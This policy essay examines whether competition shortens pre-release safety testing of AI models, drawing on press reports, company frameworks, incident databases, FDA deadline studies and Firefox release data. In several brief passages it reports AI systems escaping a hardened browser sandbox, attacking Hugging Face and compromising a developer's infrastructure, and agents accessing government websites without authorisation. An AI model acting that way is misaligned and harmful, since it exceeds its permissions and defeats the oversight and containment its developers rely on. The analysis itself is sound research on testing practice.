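Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's preparedness work, defended faster testing, saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI explained its approach in more detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said new training methods allowed it to release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. OpenAI would check those tests from time to time with "deep dives", such as red teaming by experts or laboratory studies.

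Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same eight people. Eight sources is a good number for a report on a company's internal practices, and OpenAI's defence fits what those sources described. But people who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the accounts don't show how much time each tester had for each model.

Testing each version for less time also doesn't necessarily mean less testing overall. A tester who spends one week on each of thirteen versions works for about three months in total, and automated tests can cover more in a week than people could in 2023. The shorter time matters most for work that automation can't speed up much, such as a laboratory study or an expert's search for new ways to attack a model.

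OpenAI has also given some testers much longer. GPT-4o's outside red teamers had several months with versions of the model before its launch, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

It is harder to show that competition caused the cuts. According to Windows Central, one tester thought OpenAI wanted to release its models faster because demand for them had grown. High demand would give even a monopolist a reason to hurry, but competition adds pressure because customers who don't want to wait can go elsewhere.

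### What outside evaluators say

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests even in the time they had.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made one of the few on-the-record comments about this. He told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators who complain may therefore lose access to the next model, so public complaints probably understate the problem. But evaluators also have an interest in asking for more time and access, because both would make their work easier.

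SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is more precise. SecureBio had 22 days before the release, which was enough time to find a regression and check OpenAI's correction. But it studied only biological misuse, and evaluators who had enough time may be more willing to publish their dates than those who had three days.

More time would not solve every problem with testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test, one that would require models to exploit unpublished software flaws. To build it, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A week with a good test can be more useful than a month with one that every new model passes, so a company that cuts its testing budget can make its testing less useful without changing the schedule.

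### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Axios reported that more than two dozen sources had described debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted them to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

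OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources at two companies are strong evidence that many employees are worried, but weaker evidence about testing, because a fear that executives will choose profit is a prediction. No source is reported as saying that a particular release received too little testing. The sources also described models the companies had not yet released, so some were worried about decisions that might still go the way they wanted.

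Employees risk more when they speak on the record, because criticising the whole industry's pace under their own name can damage their standing with colleagues and investors. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The risk may have been smaller in this case, because the company's chief executive had just published an essay on the same theme.

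A dispute from August 2026 shows how a report with unnamed sources can be partly right. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but named separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement work, all reporting to its head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagreed about whether that amounted to disbanding the team. In the case of the report of shorter testing in 2025, sources and the company may likewise have agreed that testing had become faster but not on whether it had become worse.

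### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, under four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer did this.
- It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
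- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause covers safeguards, such as filters against requests for weapons, and doesn't allow OpenAI to skip tests. But a company that has accepted weaker safeguards may have less reason to test them thoroughly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

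The argument for it is that safeguards do little good if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. If anyone could download an equally capable model with no filters, OpenAI's filters would mostly inconvenience researchers with legitimate questions. But a person with harmful intentions may use the product they already have instead of looking for the least protected model, and hundreds of millions of people already have ChatGPT.

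OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom". The condition gives limited protection because it compares OpenAI only with the developer whose release triggered the clause. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous requests and that developer's stopped 20%, OpenAI could cut its rate to 25% and still meet the condition. The main limit is OpenAI's judgment that the overall risk would not rise.

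Confirming that a rival lacks safeguards would be hard too. Outsiders still disagree about which safeguards Grok 4 had at launch, even after xAI published its model card.

Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. It doesn't have to announce how much this affected its decision. A competitor's weakly protected release could therefore make OpenAI's own safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause.

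The clause probably still applies. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But OpenAI linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September when it explained its decision on GPT-6 Astra, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since. In that decision, OpenAI added safeguards and concluded that they sufficiently reduced the risk. It did not cite weaker safeguards at any competitor.

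### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic made a broader change when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier editions committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new edition separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group.

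Anthropic justified the change largely by pointing to competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also thought that a single company could not meet some of the highest security standards without government help.

The race model supports this argument only in part. If one of two teams drops out, the other has no competitor and no reason to skimp on precautions, but in a race of five, four teams would still be competing and the winner may be less careful than the team that left. Anthropic has several capable competitors, so its situation resembles the five-team race. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, no company pauses until someone forces all of them to.

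The revision is direct evidence that competition can weaken a company's promises. It doesn't show that Anthropic spends less time testing its models, and Anthropic can still choose to pause. In August 2026 the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders could have compared such a decision with a public commitment under the earlier policy, but now they depend more on the company's own assessment.

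### OpenAI's pauses and the delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down despite competition.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities; paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
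| 18 August | Published an account of the two-week pause; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

A model with Critical hacking abilities can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first said that Astra might have these abilities in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after it reached that conclusion. Further tests confirmed that Astra had them. In one test, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

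The delay allowed OpenAI to make Astra safer. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Some of this improvement came from alignment work that had begun long before August, so the scores don't show how much the extra weeks contributed.

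In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

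OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had recently disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A week into the pause, it confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

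The pauses slowed work on OpenAI's most capable models, but the delays were short and much of the company's work continued. GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first announced its concerns, and the delay may have been shorter than that, because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date. During the September pause, the company released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed a week later by another, GPT-6.1 Sol.

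### Other reasons for OpenAI to slow down

One reason for OpenAI not to carry on as before was the risk of legal action. Its own Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking abilities until it has specified suitable safeguards, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI may not have followed the framework exactly. In August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level for Astra, it continued some of the model's training under stricter controls. By the time it formally rated Astra as Critical, it had decided on safeguards. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached it.

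Political pressure was growing as well. American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI also faced a voluntary federal review of its models, and its president was due at a White House meeting the day after the company confirmed the delay. A company that has already slowed down can argue more convincingly against stricter rules.

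Investors could have pushed OpenAI either to pause or to keep releasing products. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A second attack on another company would have frightened investors, but so would a long gap between products. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Heidecke and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics had already left.

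Real danger best explains where OpenAI slowed down. If OpenAI had only wanted to improve its reputation, it could have delayed the public release and continued training in private. But it also paused internal work that outsiders could not see and spent computing power on monitoring its own models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that attacked Hugging Face had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. A company whose models can break into its own systems has a selfish reason to be careful, like the developers in *To regulate or not* who bear the consequences of their own accidents.

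These motives reinforce one another, so the pauses can't show how OpenAI would behave if it discovered a less frightening problem that would never become public. OpenAI does not think companies alone can solve the problem of speed. In October it called for joint action by the leading developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". A shared slowdown would hurt OpenAI less than pausing alone, so it has an interest in making that argument. But its call for joint action also implies that it expects competition to limit how long any one company will wait.

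## Incident statistics, and what drug approval and software show

If competition pushes developers to test less, harmful incidents after release should become more common. No published study appears to have checked this for general-purpose AI models. The public incident databases don't record how much testing a model had, and the incident reports that companies file under SB 53 and the EU rules are confidential. Researchers have better data on AI medical devices, prescription drugs and the Firefox web browser.

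### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of alleged harm or near harm involving AI systems. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles about the same event. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

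Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that the count for most types of harm is probably a minimum, even in a database that overcounts some incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect much fuller data about their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse it.

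*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) used the AI Incident Database to examine whether accountability works once a system has caused harm. It did not examine what the developer had tested beforehand. The study began with 1,365 records and kept 480 (35%) after removing older incidents and cases such as scams and copyright disputes. Any count of incidents therefore depends a great deal on what the researchers include.

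The newer reports required by law are unlikely to fill the gap soon. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported under SB 53, but the data will be anonymised and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to match incidents to particular versions. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover the Hugging Face attack. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

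### Recalls of AI medical devices

The closest data on AI come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices through a route that doesn't require a new trial on patients, so only some devices are clinically tested before they reach hospitals. The FDA also keeps public records of recalls.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to these records and found recalls for 60. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

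A second study found a similar pattern but leaves more doubt about the cause. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Recalls affected 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one. The intervals around these two estimates overlapped almost completely.

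The threefold difference shrank to about a third. Hardware may explain much of the difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. If devices with hardware also lacked clinical studies more often, hardware faults would make missing studies look more dangerous than they are.

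Ren and colleagues could not tell whether a clinical study existed for another 180 devices. These devices had a recall rate of 7.2%, close to the rate for devices known to have no study. Some of the manufacturers may have done no study and others may not have published one, and a missing system card is ambiguous in the same way.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Comparing each chatbot's incident count with the length of its testing would be misleading, because the most popular models would look the worst. A model with 100 million users and 500 reported incidents has ten times as many incidents as one with 2 million users and 50 incidents, but it has only five per million users, compared with 25 per million for the smaller one. Developers rarely publish how many people use each version, so outsiders usually can't correct for this.

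Developers also tend to test their most capable models hardest, because those models could do the most harm. Suppose a company tests major launches for four weeks and minor updates for three days. Serious incidents follow 10% of the launches and 2% of the updates, so longer testing appears to make incidents five times as likely. But if 20% of the launches would have led to incidents after only three days of testing, the extra testing halved the risk. A fair comparison needs releases that were about equally risky before testing began.

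Incidents are also hard to link to a specific model version. An incident record may name ChatGPT without identifying the snapshot, and no provider lets outsiders match the deployed model to its test results. Providers also mostly keep the amount of testing secret.

Reporting habits change as well. In Canada, reports of adverse drug reactions rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions rose by 107%, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Reports per prescription therefore more than quadrupled. The share of new drugs that Canada later withdrew stayed about the same, so people may have become more likely to report a reaction. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation and states that its reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

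Finally, incident counts for released models leave out the benefit of tests that prevent a release. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so the model could not cause an incident among the public.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would treat each version release as one case and include the versions that developers cancelled. Researchers would need the following for each:

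- the snapshot's identifier and a description of what changed
- the tests, with their dates and staff hours, and whether they covered this version or a related one
- the developer's estimate of the risk before testing began
- the number of conversations people had with the version
- the share of harmful responses in a random sample of those conversations, graded by people who don't know how much testing took place

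If developers sampled conversations, they would not have to rely on news coverage. They could also keep a randomly chosen 1% of users on the previous version for a few weeks. Comparing the two groups would show what the update itself changed, even if the product was attracting new kinds of users at the same time.

Developers would still test riskier versions more unless the amount of testing were assigned at random. Every routine update could go through the developer's usual checks, and a coin toss could then decide whether it also got two weeks of expert red teaming. No update would get less testing than it does now, which makes this experiment easier to justify than one that removes checks.

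The experiment would need many updates. Suppose 20% of updates with the usual checks cause a serious safety regression in public use, and the extra red teaming would cut that to 10%. The standard formula for comparing two failure rates, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1² = 196 updates in each group.

At one update every 17 days, OpenAI would need about 18 years to produce all 392 updates. Ten companies working at the same pace could produce them in less than two years. Measuring how much each update changed the rate of harmful responses, instead of classing it as a success or a failure, would probably further reduce the number of updates needed.

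The EU's AI Office could start this work, because it receives both Model Reports and serious incident reports. It would also need usage figures, and serious incidents alone may be too rare to reveal a pattern. If companies refused to randomise, researchers could look for releases that companies had rushed because of an outside event, such as a developer conference or a rival's launch. Researchers have studied drug approval in a similar way.

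### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. It had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing some of the money. The deadline for priority drugs was six months. For other drugs it was twelve months at first and ten from 1997.

Approvals began to cluster just before these dates. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a priority drug in a given month if it had not already done so. Under the new deadlines, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

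Carpenter had already linked the rush to safety problems in a 2008 study with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved near a deadline with other drugs, counting those later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

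The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, among drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 approved shortly before a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio of the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but replied that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. He stood by his conclusion and published his raw data and a 151-page memo.

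The 2012 study extended the work to 337 drugs approved up to 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience with the FDA. Near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5% of other drugs received such a warning, about 15% of near-deadline drugs would.

FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two co-authors, Schick and Lanthier, also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 study had left out obvious confounding factors and that its data contained clear errors. With corrected data and additional factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and later safety problems.

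The corrected 2008 percentages correspond to only about 13 near-deadline drugs with severe problems and 11 others, so a few disputed warnings can change the result considerably. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues addressed this by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that had similar review times before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. The link is plausible, but the FDA's economists have given good reasons not to treat it as settled.

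Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that a longer review is safer, because a priority drug approved in the sixth month had a longer review than one approved in the fourth. The problem is probably the rush at the end, when Carpenter and colleagues suspect officials give too little attention to warning labels and plans for managing known risks. On total review time, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* cites separate studies that found more safety problems after accelerated or shorter approvals.

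### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Mozilla used to release a major version of Firefox about once a year. In 2011 it began releasing one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, a 2012 study by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, compared versions from before and after the switch, using crash reports that Firefox sends automatically.

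| Measure | Yearly releases | Six-week releases |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-related bugs reported per day after release | Similar | Similar |
| Crashes per day | Similar | Similar |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of bugs fixed during testing | Higher | Lower |

"Similar" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With seven major versions and 29 minor ones, they could have missed a moderate change. They divided the number of bugs by the days until the next release, because a version that stays in use longer collects more reports. AI incident counts would need the same kind of correction.

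Faster releases may not have caused the fall in running time, even though it looks like their clearest drawback. Khomh, Adams and colleagues followed up in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (2014) by asking six Mozilla employees about the findings, and two replied. One said the decline began around Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, and probably came from unrelated changes. The other suspected faults that arose when engineers combined code from separate projects.

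According to the follow-up, the typical fix became quicker partly because developers fixed a smaller share of bugs and left harder ones for later versions.

Each new version of Firefox spent six weeks in each of three test channels before its public release. The first channel had about 100,000 people, the second 1 million and the third 10 million. Four versions were moving through the system at any time. Firefox therefore shows that a company can release often and still give every version at least 18 weeks of development and testing. It is little evidence about what happens when a company cuts the testing itself from months to days.

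### What carries over to AI models

A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than a drug or a browser. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, whereas almost 20% of Firefox users kept using an outdated version long after a new one appeared. Easy reversal is a reason to test an update less if its likely faults are mild, but this reason doesn't apply to open-weight models.

Withdrawing a version also can't reverse the harm it has already done. A Firefox crash usually wastes a little of the user's time, but a chatbot can persuade somebody to make a dangerous decision, and an agent can leak private data or damage another company's systems. Those harms are closer to a severe drug reaction, which taking the drug off the market doesn't undo.

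Firefox's quick repairs are only a partial guide to fixing AI models. A crash is obvious, and the automatic report includes the version and a record of what the program was doing, so engineers can often find the faulty code. When a chatbot flatters someone, there is no obvious failure and no automatic report. If the repair involves retraining, the new version also needs testing.

Drug approval differs from AI release mainly in who decides. The FDA's reviewers don't work for the drug company, and they can refuse approval. AI developers mostly judge their own models, and usually nobody outside the company can stop a rushed release. If Carpenter is right, an outside reviewer would not completely solve the problem, because a regulator with a fixed deadline and a financial penalty for missing it might also approve AI models too hastily.

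After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised an alpha phase, which resembles Firefox's first test channel. Developers could follow such a phase by widening access in steps. Staged access is much less suitable for finding dangerous capabilities, because one of the first 100,000 users could use the model in a serious attack. Developers need to test for these capabilities before anyone outside the company gets access.
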